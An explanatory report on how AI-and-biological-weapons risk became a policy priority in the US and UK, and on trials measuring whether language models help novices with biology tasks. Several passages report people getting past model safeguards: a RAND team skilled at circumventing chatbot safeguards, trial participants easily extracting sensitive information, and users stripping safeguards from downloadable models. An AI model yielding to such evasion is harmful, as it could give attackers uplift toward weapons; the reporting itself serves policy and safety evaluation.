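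The warnings of 2023 were largely about what future models would do, and neither Dario Amodei nor OpenAI said that existing models were enough to make a weapon. Officials were reacting to how quickly models were improving and to what specialists expected next. That can be sensible, but the surge of attention is not by itself evidence that the danger had arrived.

The change of administration in 2025 provides a better test of whether attention depended on particular officials. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) reports that as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. The team shrank after Trump returned, and at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. If attention had depended on Biden's staff, it should have faded for good.

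Attention recovered in 2026. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the change to Mythos, an Anthropic model whose skill at finding ways into computer systems worried the government. Officials who had ended Biden's testing requirements now wanted to examine models before release. According to the Inquirer, OpenAI then held a series of briefings on biological risks with the White House and half a dozen agencies.

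This is fairly strong evidence that new capabilities can influence officials of either party, even those who came to office opposed to regulating AI. The capability need not be biological, since Mythos alarmed the government as a hacking tool and concern about biology grew at the same time. The evidence is imperfect because the administration had already included biosecurity in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, well before Mythos.

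The timing also supports the view that demonstrations drove the growth of attention. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* traces a sequence from OpenAI's safety document for GPT-4 to the classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which the journal Science covered in a news story. Many more reports followed and, in the Bulletin's account, helped make policymakers at the highest levels aware of the subject. Sunak's warning, the Bletchley summit and Biden's order came that autumn.

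A sequence like this does not show that one step caused the next. The demonstrations were partly a product of existing concern, since Anthropic hired Casagrande's company to look for a danger and Kevin Esvelt designed the MIT exercise because he was already worried. They are more useful for explaining how that concern reached particular people, such as the officials who saw Casagrande's box of test tubes.

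Scientific advances have sometimes led to rules even though no one had been harmed. *Biosecurity Assessments for Emerging Transdisciplinary Biotechnologies* gives the example of recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms. Concern about it in the early 1970s led scientists to hold the Asilomar conference, which resulted in safety guidelines from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that laboratories still use. The NIH could attach rules to its grants because it paid for much of the research. The White House had no similar power over a private drug company's software in 2022.

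### What the pandemic contributed

COVID-19 killed millions of people and shut down much of the world economy, so officials in 2023 already knew how much harm a pandemic could do. CNAS writes that experts began to warn about AI and bioterrorism "not long after" the pandemic had shown how catastrophic biological events could be. News From The States credits the pandemic with raising awareness of biosecurity around the world.

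The order of events is less straightforward than CNAS suggests. Experts warned about software and weapon design in 2014, and several reports discussed AI by name before COVID-19. If the pandemic had been enough to start the surge in attention, the surge should have come in 2020 or 2021. More papers appeared in those years, and the US AI commission gave its warning, but governments set up no programme on AI and biology.

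The pandemic also drew attention to other dangers. A long argument over whether the virus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory turned research that alters pathogens into a political issue in the United States. Trump's biosecurity order of May 2025 was mainly about that research.

Attention to disease can rise and fall with outbreaks. The Trump administration removed all the staff from the White House pandemic office, then revived it as Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026, according to the Inquirer. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a "boom-and-bust cycle" of White House interest in leading on biosecurity that has lasted nearly 30 years and six administrations (CGSR, 2026). Even without AI, attention would therefore probably have risen somewhat after COVID-19 and later declined.

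COVID-19 probably made later warnings about AI more persuasive, but this is very hard to measure because we would need to know how officials would have received the same warnings without a recent pandemic.

### The foundation, the fellows and RAND

Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It places both biosecurity and advanced AI under global catastrophic risks, so it had a reason to notice where they overlapped. It also supported people in both fields before ChatGPT's release. The grants database of Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, lists $2,869,940 in January 2022 for training and full-time fellowships "related to AI or biosecurity policy", under *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)*.

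The strongest version of the network explanation is that this money had produced people with the right knowledge and contacts by the time the policy window opened. In October 2023 Politico investigated the fellowships, by then run by the Horizon Institute for Public Service. According to the summary in Lazzaro (2023), *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Politico found that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the three senators leading on AI under Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. So did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Blumenthal chaired the July 2023 hearing at which Amodei gave his forecast.

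Other fellows worked at the Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Department, the two departments that Biden's order required to commission work on AI and biological weapons. This is suggestive, but Lazzaro does not report that the fellows were involved in those parts of the order or in choosing witnesses for the hearing.

The funder published its grants and Horizon listed its fellows on its website, so Lazzaro's description of the influence as covert seems too strong. The arrangement was also legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970. Conflict of interest is the better objection. Critics told Politico that the network steered Washington towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would constrain technology companies sooner.

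Mike Levine, an Open Philanthropy spokesman, replied that the foundation was separate from Horizon. As quoted by The New American, a partisan magazine that retold the Politico story, he said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship while working as consultants to Open Philanthropy, an arrangement meant to last until they could set up their own organisation and pay the fellows themselves. He denied that the foundation had a say in choosing, training or placing fellows.

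Horizon's supporters argue that it meets a real need. Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* describes an effort to bring technical knowledge into a government that had struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy. Most of the fellows had backgrounds in AI or biotechnology. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, written for potential donors, says that everyone who had completed the fellowship stayed in policy or public service, which supporters will see as a success and critics as influence that lasts long after the grant ends.

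RAND's role is better documented. Its president, Jason Matheny, had founded CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million to spend at Matheny's discretion, and he chose a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* dates the grant to April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* records another $10.5 million in October 2023, also to be spent at his discretion.

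Biden signed his order on AI at the end of that month. In December Politico reported that RAND had helped draft it. The fullest account available here is a hostile one, a letter to Matheny from the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (September 2024). According to the letter, Politico found that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the rules on reporting models and the provisions on biological weapons and DNA screening. Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before the signing.

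The letter adds that the order includes all six recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. RAND's advice may have shaped the order, but the match doesn't prove it. Alstott testified less than six weeks before Biden signed the order, when work on it had been going on for months, and he may have been recommending in public what he knew officials were already planning. Several other groups were also asking for similar things.

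The letter is unreliable in places. It presents the order as part of a campaign to censor Americans, and wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies". The letter's point about personal ties is stronger, because Matheny was one of five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, when Biden signed the order, which affected Anthropic.

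RAND described its work more modestly. According to the Senate letter, a spokesperson said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. Spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday also defended the work, saying that RAND exists to research important subjects and share the results, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023). Governments routinely ask think tanks for drafts, but this case was unusual because the think tank had received large gifts from a funder with a strong view on the subject.

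The dates make it unlikely that the gifts simply bought the order. The larger gift arrived in the month the order was signed, too late to have paid for most of the drafting. The April gift could have supported some of the drafting, but the database does not mention the order. Matheny had also warned senators about AI and biological weapons in March 2023, before either gift.

Earlier, while at the White House, Matheny hired Ben Buchanan from CSET to work on AI policy, according to documents released under freedom of information law and reported in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of CSET's funding, giving it $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor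 in Anthropic's first funding round, in early 2021.

Buchanan told the newspaper that he had broken no law or ethics rule and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner itself warns that such ties do not prove control, since donors often support people who already agree with them. CSET's work is a good reason to take that warning seriously, because we would not expect a centre that existed to spread alarm to point out, as CSET's researchers did, that people could find dangerous biological information and cause harm without AI.

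The network probably affected the content of policy more than the amount of attention. The White House lost its biosecurity specialists in 2025. Interest in AI and biology still returned, but the replacement for the DNA screening framework came out 15 months late. The officials left to do the work had included a junior fellow without a security clearance and a part-timer from RAND. One former White House expert told the Inquirer that the administration had damaged its own ability to write lasting policy.

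### What the companies stood to gain

A company that warns its next model might help someone start a pandemic also implies that the model will be very powerful. Critics have suggested that talk of future catastrophe can also help companies by distracting from present complaints, such as bias or the use of copyrighted work. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that licensing AI developers would entrench the large companies in Open Philanthropy's network.

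If this explanation is right, companies should support rules that cost their competitors more than themselves, and there is some evidence that they do. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory testing, which Anthropic was already doing voluntarily. AI executives later backed compulsory DNA screening, whose costs fall on DNA suppliers. In July 2026 OpenAI said its tests indicated that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lacked the biological safeguards that American companies use. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed Trump's June 2026 order on reviewing advanced models.

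However, a company that sincerely feared biological misuse would have done all of these things too. Companies' behaviour when their warnings cost them money is more informative. Anthropic restricted biological questions on its most powerful model so tightly that researchers complained, and it kept Mythos from most customers. When it planned to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, the White House opposed the plan, so Anthropic's alarm about its own product had helped to limit sales. But Anthropic had added 150 organisations to the Mythos group by June, and it loosened the biological restrictions in August 2026 after the complaints.

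Companies influenced the debate by paying for much of the testing, deciding which results to publish and briefing officials in private. But none of the press investigations found a message or memo in which a company decided to raise the issue of biological risk for commercial advantage, so the claim that companies had this motive remains conjecture.

### The same alarm, ten years earlier

Synthetic biology, which aims to make living things easier to engineer, caused very similar alarm in the 2000s. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, drew on years of attending meetings in both fields, a review of documents and a workshop with 23 participants. They identified five "myths" that kept recurring in policy discussions. They used the word to mean misleading assumptions powerful enough to attract money and shape policy, rather than simple falsehoods. One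 myth was that synthetic biology was "de-skilling" biology, so that terrorists without much training could exploit it. Another was that cheap DNA would make dangerous agents easy to build.

Leaders in synthetic biology had encouraged the alarm. Drew Endy and Rob Carlson promoted the field by predicting that its tools and skills would spread widely, and both pointed out that people might misuse them. In 2009 two political scientists working for an American synthetic biology research centre described the field as "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* explains that outsiders are a greater threat if the leaders' promise is true, and less of a threat if skill still matters, but in that case the field is less revolutionary than its leaders promised.

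Laboratories at the time could do much less than the promises suggested. Even with professors helping them, students in an international competition to engineer microbes tended to specialize because there wasn't time for everyone to learn the basic laboratory work. Experts at the workshop compared the field to aircraft engineering, where manufacturers build planes from standard parts but a member of the public could not build and fly one.

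AI companies are in the same position as the synthetic biologists. A company that promises every scientist an expert assistant also implies that every would-be terrorist could have one, unless its safeguards work. Filippa Lentzos, one of the three critics of the synthetic biology myths, later co-wrote the 2022 drug-discovery paper, so her scepticism about one alarm evidently didn't stop her from taking a specific danger from AI seriously.

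Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who had criticised that paper as alarmist, argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that people have told the same story about each new technology since the 1980s. Her example is a Soviet factory in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon designed elsewhere, even though it had received samples and extensive protocols. Scientists from the original institute had to work alongside the staff, and adapting the process to local conditions then took another three years of testing. Because trained staff with extensive protocols had this much trouble, she doubts that a beginner with a chatbot would do well.

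The history is a good reason to distrust predictions based only on access to information, but the latest one could still be right, since a new technology may remove a barrier that earlier ones did not. A chatbot, unlike a protocol, can also give advice after a failure, though Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that a beginner could tell whether the advice was correct.

Kathleen Vogel of Arizona State University has studied why threat assessments of newer technologies repeatedly overlook barriers of skill and organisation. She and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that these barriers were important in the American and Soviet weapons programmes. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank, Vogel writes that biological threat assessment now focuses mostly on the AI technology itself. She thinks AI could become a concern for weapons development but considers this a distant possibility.

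Vogel also discusses using AI to produce threat assessments. Such a system could quickly search scientific papers, purchase records and satellite images for suspicious activity, but it can only work with information that someone has recorded in usable form. It cannot assess hands-on skill and is poor at inferring intent. Human analysts face a milder version of the same problem. They can easily include the price of DNA or a model's test score in a briefing, but they may need years to find out whether a secretive group works well together. An assessment based on what is easiest to count will therefore tend to make the technology look like the main factor.

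If officials worry about every new technology that becomes famous, they would have worried about AI and biology in 2023 however well chatbots performed. ChatGPT became famous and useful at the same time, so the timing can't show whether its fame or its capabilities caused the concern. The scale of the response is harder to explain as a habitual reaction to new technology, because synthetic biology led to studies and voluntary guidance on DNA orders, while AI led within about a year to testing institutes, reporting rules and a funding condition.

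### Officials looking for a concrete risk

Some officials were already working on AI and national security before 2023. ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* describes a small team in the Biden White House that acted early to restrict exports of advanced chips. After ChatGPT's release, the subject became a priority for the president. Biden discussed AI with Barack Obama over lunch in June 2023 and was involved throughout the drafting of the executive order on AI, a White House official told ABC News, as reported by Good Morning America. In August, the president's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, promised that new safeguards would come quickly, according to Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks...* (2023).

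People writing an order quickly need examples that colleagues will understand and that the government can act on. Biological weapons were a good choice because nearly everyone opposes them, several agencies already worked on them, and DNA screening was a ready-made proposal. The danger also came from people misusing a tool, which sounded more plausible than a machine turning against humanity. The summary of Buchanan's interview in Geopolitics Decanted's *All Things AI* dismisses "Terminator AIs" but not "evil people using AI". Lalitha Sundaram, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that biological misuse has often been one of the most evocative examples of how AI could cause harm.

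The documents fit this explanation well. Biology appeared as one item in general texts about AI: the companies' commitments of July 2023, Biden's order and the Bletchley Declaration. If specialists in biological weapons had led the change, we might instead expect it to have begun in their own forums, such as the treaty meetings.

An official looking for concrete risks could also have chosen hacking or fraud, which were already happening. Biden's order covered nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons too, but it gave biological ones particular attention. The most likely reasons are the red-teaming results, the advice from RAND and others, and the memory of COVID-19. Buchanan, who now advises Anthropic, said in 2026 that the administration had been "very alert" to the issue, according to AlterNet. He was speaking about his own record, and the remark is not evidence of what had made the administration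 alert.

### Why the treaty was slower

National leaders could act more freely than the members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), who needed consensus even to recommend a science committee. Biden could issue an executive order on his own authority, and Rishi Sunak could call a summit and set up a testing institute without agreement from Iran or Russia.

Washington and London also had more staff and better access to AI companies. Biden's White House biosecurity team alone was several times the size of the treaty's support unit. American officials could invite Anthropic and OpenAI to a meeting, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The treaty gave its members no direct authority over companies that released chatbots.

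The political timing also differed. ChatGPT created a demand for AI policy in Washington and London that biosecurity could benefit from, while diplomats in Geneva had no AI policy to write and were still occupied with their older disputes.

In the United States, the fast decisions came from the executive rather than Congress. Congress has passed neither the 2023 bill on AI and biosecurity nor a law on DNA screening, and its members, like the treaty's, have to agree with one another before acting. But executive decisions could be undone by another president just as fast as they were made. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day, while the working group that the treaty's members created in 2022 still exists.

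### How strong is the case for each?

The best-supported explanation combines two of the six. A sudden improvement in general-purpose AI made governments want an AI policy, and officials then looked for serious risks they could act on. The timing in 2023 fits, biosecurity appears where this explanation implies it should, and a similar pattern occurred in 2026 under a president with very different views.

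There is also good evidence that a small network of specialists influenced what governments did. RAND acknowledged its part in the order, and the grants are on record. It is less certain that the order would have looked very different without the foundation's money, because OpenAI, Helena, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and others were raising the same issues. However, some of these groups shared people and evidence. Demonstrations reached the White House, but nobody has shown that any one of them changed a decision.

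COVID-19 probably contributed to the growth of attention, but the evidence is mostly that commentators mention it. The claim that companies raised the alarm for profit has the weakest support, even though their interests are obvious. The documents that journalists have obtained so far are mainly about hiring and funding. We would learn much more from successive drafts of section 4 that showed who added the passages on biology and when.

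## Did tests bear out the early warnings?

President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, before anyone had published a controlled test of whether chatbots help people plan a biological attack. The first two tests appeared in January 2024, and neither found a statistically significant effect. Later studies have shown that AI helps beginners a great deal with written and computer-based biology tasks. The evidence that it helps them with hands-on laboratory work is much weaker, and most of it concerns models that newer ones have surpassed.

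### RAND's attack planners

RAND, whose staff had contributed to the order, ran the first test with models available in summer 2023. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes 15 teams of three researchers who played attackers. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan for one of four scenarios, such as a doomsday cult seeking a global catastrophe. The main comparison covered 12 teams with a mixture of relevant skills. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed language models.

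Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). RAND combined the biology and security scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a high score in one would do less to offset a low score in the other. A plan with 9 for security and 1 for biology would get 3, while an ordinary average would give it 5.

The teams with only the internet averaged 3.52, and the teams with a language model averaged 3.30. The p-value for this difference was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 64 out of 100 trials. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if that figure is below 5 in 100. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

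The results of the three remaining teams suggest that a team's members mattered more than its tools. Two teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last, although both had a model. A team skilled at getting around chatbots' safeguards came first, but RAND attributed its success in biology mainly to careful reading of scientific papers. That team also skipped the formal scoring discussion, which lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

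One of the two models refused so many questions that its users went back to search engines. The trial tested the models with their safeguards on, so a version that answered freely might have helped more. Mouton and colleagues also cautioned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker.

### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 current or former students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI gave 25 randomly chosen people from each group GPT-4 as well as the internet, and gave the rest only the internet. Everyone worked alone on five research tasks. Gryphon Scientific, Rocco Casagrande's company, wrote the tasks, and its experts graded the answers without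 knowing who had used GPT-4.

On a 10-point scale for accuracy, the biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on average than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons it had made. Such corrections are normal practice because, at the usual threshold, about one in 20 comparisons can be expected to look significant by luck. But a footnote adds that the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy, so choosing that single measure in advance could have led to a more alarming headline.

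The biologists used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so we can't tell whether the biologists gained more because they knew more or because of the version they used. OpenAI found no sign that GPT-4 saved time. Its testers in 2023 had reported saving hours, but the tasks in the trial took only 20 to 30 minutes each, so there was less time to save.

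In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Walsh (2024) argued that both trials were so limited that they were more useful for designing better research than for drawing definitive conclusions.

### How a small trial can miss a real effect

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a beginner has a 10 per cent chance of completing a task with the internet alone, and that AI doubles this to 20 per cent. That would be an important effect. In a trial with 25 people in each group, we would expect two or three successes without AI and five with it. But about one time in five, the AI group would do no better than the other group, just by chance.

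The expected result, five successes in the AI group against two in the other, would not settle the question either. If AI made no difference and everyone had a 15 per cent chance of success, the AI group would still finish at least three successes ahead about one time in six. With 1,000 people in each group, the expected result would be about 200 successes against 100, and luck would almost never produce so large a gap.

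A result that is "not statistically significant" may mean only that the trial was too small to distinguish an effect from luck. RAND's main comparison had just four teams without a model, and their scores ranged from 2.99 to 4.32. OpenAI acknowledged that its trial could detect only very large effects. It also pointed out that ordinary statistical methods are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, and that in a warning system a missed danger could do much more harm than a false alarm.

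### The sceptics' case

In December 2024 Peppin and colleagues reviewed the published evidence and found it thin. Their table of studies that tested language models on people has only four entries. One is the exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which did not compare the models with the internet. The others are the RAND and OpenAI trials and a test by Anthropic, which reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model but did not publish enough detail for outsiders to judge the result. Gryphon took part in the last three, so they were not fully independent of one another. But Casagrande had been one of the most prominent people warning of the risk in 2023, so it is hard to argue that his company's involvement biased the results towards reassurance.

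The review's main argument is that information is only an early step. Someone who wants to cause harm must also obtain materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work, test the result and release it. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five steps and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The overall chance of success is about 3 per cent. An AI system that makes one step certain raises this to about 6 per cent. An alarmed reader and a sceptic can then both be right, because AI has doubled the risk but the attacker will still probably fail.

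The record of past attacks offers some support for the sceptics. Mouton and colleagues found that only 36 of the 209,706 attacks in a terrorism database covering 50 years involved a biological weapon. OpenAI was surprised by how easily participants in its study found dangerous information online without AI. Since biological attacks remain rare, it concluded that the main obstacle is more likely to be laboratory access or expertise than information. This fits the older argument about tacit knowledge. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials.

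This argument has limits as a guide to policy. Few terrorists have tried to use biological weapons, so no one can tell from the record how many would try if the work seemed easier. The review also covered only a few trials, all on models from 2023 or early 2024. Several of its authors worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which build language models and would benefit from lighter rules, although most came from universities and research institutes. The review limited its conclusion to current systems and did not rule out a risk from later ones.

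### Tests of old models expire

A finding of no uplift applies only to the models tested, and RAND's were already about six months old when it published its results. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised two years of its testing in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2022, models scored below biologists with doctorates on the institute's open-ended biology questions. They passed the biologists in early 2024, soon after the RAND and OpenAI trials appeared, and by 2025 the best model scored up to 60 per cent higher than the biologists.

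Scores on practical questions changed in a similar way. On a test about solving problems in virology experiments, the leading model answered 43.8 per cent of questions correctly, against 22.1 per cent for virologists working in their own specialities, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, reports that the model, OpenAI's o3, beat 94 per cent of the experts. Sceptics had expected such questions to require laboratory experience.

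In 2025 RAND published a very different conclusion from that of its 2024 trial. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They based this on examples of what models could explain, which is weaker evidence than a comparison between people with and without AI.

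High test scores can also mislead. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) examines how far such scores fall short of estimating real danger. An expert writing a test question knows what to ask and includes the relevant facts, while a beginner may leave out the fact that matters.

### Help on paper

Two studies tested newer models on beginners and found large effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 people with little biology experience eight sets of difficult questions and computer tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 2.63 to 6.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. On three of the four question sets that experts had also taken,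 beginners with AI did better than experts with only the internet.

The models often did better still when they worked alone, so the participants were not using them to their full ability. This suggests that the same models would help more as people learn to use them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

The British institute asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for a difficult virology task. Those with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible set, compared with people using only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the chance of success by less than that. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times their odds would correspond to a success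 rate of 54 per cent, which is still a large increase but 2.7 times the internet group's rate. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* therefore probably overstated the effect when it reported that AI made success almost five times more likely.

The institute had laboratory staff test some AI-written instructions to check that its scoring was realistic. These tests make the results stronger evidence than a grader's scores alone, but the beginners in the comparison wrote instructions rather than following them.

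### Safeguards without proof of danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, including filters to block help with biological and similar weapons and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require these protections, though it had not established that it was. OpenAI made a similar decision in July, when it released an agent that could carry out tasks for users on the web. OpenAI applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe biological harm.

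Anthropic's own trials had contributed to its decision. Zhang and colleagues write that these trials showed notable uplift for beginners on a planning task, but that such company trials had involved only about eight to ten people. In a trial this small, a few unusually good or bad participants can change the result. The results were enough to justify a precaution, but they would have been weak evidence that the model was dangerous.

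These decisions shifted the burden of proof to companies. In 2023 and 2024, people who worried about AI and biology had to provide evidence of uplift, and small trials without a significant result seemed to count against them. A company that must rule out uplift before it relaxes its safeguards can't rely on such trials, because they may have been too small to detect it.

Safeguards have improved but remain uneven. When UK AISI compared two models released six months apart, it found that the better-protected one took experts 40 times as much effort to break. But it found weaknesses in every system it tested. It also cites estimates that models anyone can download are only four to eight months behind the leading ones. Users can remove the safeguards from these downloadable models.

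One alternative is to remove dangerous material from the data before training, as the paper on the MIT exercise had proposed for language models. In October 2026 UK AISI reported that this filtering worked for protein models and left their other abilities intact, but that further training might undo its effect.

Some developers still rely on small trials. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* described a test of whether its new model, Beam, helped beginners write a plan more than an existing model, Kimi K3, did. The result was not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Reflection said it was in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

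Comparing a new model with the latest rival model helps show what one release adds. But if every developer uses this comparison, a large total increase may go unnoticed. For example, if each of eight successive models helped users 10 per cent more than the one before, each increase would look small, yet the eighth model would be more than twice as helpful as the model that preceded the first.

### Beginners in a laboratory

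The best test of tacit knowledge so far took place in Massachusetts in summer 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters turned off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory, without a teacher, to attempt five tasks that together represented the skills needed to make a virus. Assessors did not know which group each participant was in.

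The researchers had decided in advance that their main measure would be completion of three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The p-value was 0.759, so the trial gave no evidence that AI helped beginners finish the tasks.

Other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the tasks. Of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a higher proportion of the AI group than of the internet group. When the researchers later combined the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4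 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Video may be better than text at teaching some of the physical skills a beginner lacks, such as recognizing healthy cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

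Almost nobody expected so few people to finish. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Hong and colleagues report forecasts that 12 per cent would succeed with the internet and 27 per cent with AI. The specialists had overestimated both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

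The low success rates also left the trial much less sensitive than planned. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73 per cent. The trial is therefore better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one.

The trial also counts against a simple version of the tacit knowledge argument. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard without a mentor, but more than half the participants who had only the internet learned to do it. But the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the process into separate tasks.

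A smaller study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared how Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience performed with and without an AI model. It involved only about ten people, so it was mainly useful as practice for designing larger trials.

### Bad hands or bad advice?

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the Massachusetts participants' conversations and notebooks and found a cause for the result other than beginners' lack of hands-on skill, which many people had taken as proven. They looked at a task in which people first had to choose the right materials and method, which they could do entirely on a computer, and then do the work by hand.

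The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested a success rate of about 21 per cent for the hands-on part. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, which raises the success rate to 41 per cent. Language models had often given bad advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of 2026 no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes.

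The 41 per cent figure may overstate how well the whole group would have done with good advice, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Even so, the new analysis makes it harder to attribute the result to tacit knowledge alone. If bad advice caused many of the failures, better models should reduce them even without a new way to teach physical skill.

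Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further and argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on beginners' inexperience, because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Jia and colleagues work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers also contributed to the re-analysis and to the study by Zhang and colleagues. They draw on long laboratory experience, but their argument needs the same kind of test as the claim they criticise. Transformer reports that AISI's internal studies found beginners could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. That would support Jia and colleagues' view if beginners without AI did worse.

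### What the design tools could do

Tests of chatbots are weak evidence about biological design tools. In March 2025, the National Academies completed the study that Biden's order had requested, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. It found that AI tools could already design or alter relatively simple molecules, including toxins, but that none could design a new virus from scratch and researchers lacked the data to train one that could. These findings supported the experts who had been cautious about such tools in 2023.

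Part of this finding was soon out of date. Scientists have since used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. Such viruses are much simpler than those that cause human disease, and the designs were based on a known virus. The review found no published study that had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown that it worked. No responsible researcher will run that experiment, so evidence about the most serious version of this risk will remain indirect.

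### The early claims, one by one

Later evidence largely supports the warning that **chatbots would give beginners expert knowledge**, at least for written and computer-based work. Trials in early 2024 did not show this clearly, but by 2025 beginners with AI were beating experts on some question sets. There is also some indirect support for Dario Amodei's more specific claim in 2023 that models could provide information people could not find on Google or in textbooks. The experts did worse than the beginners with AI even though they could search the internet, but they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

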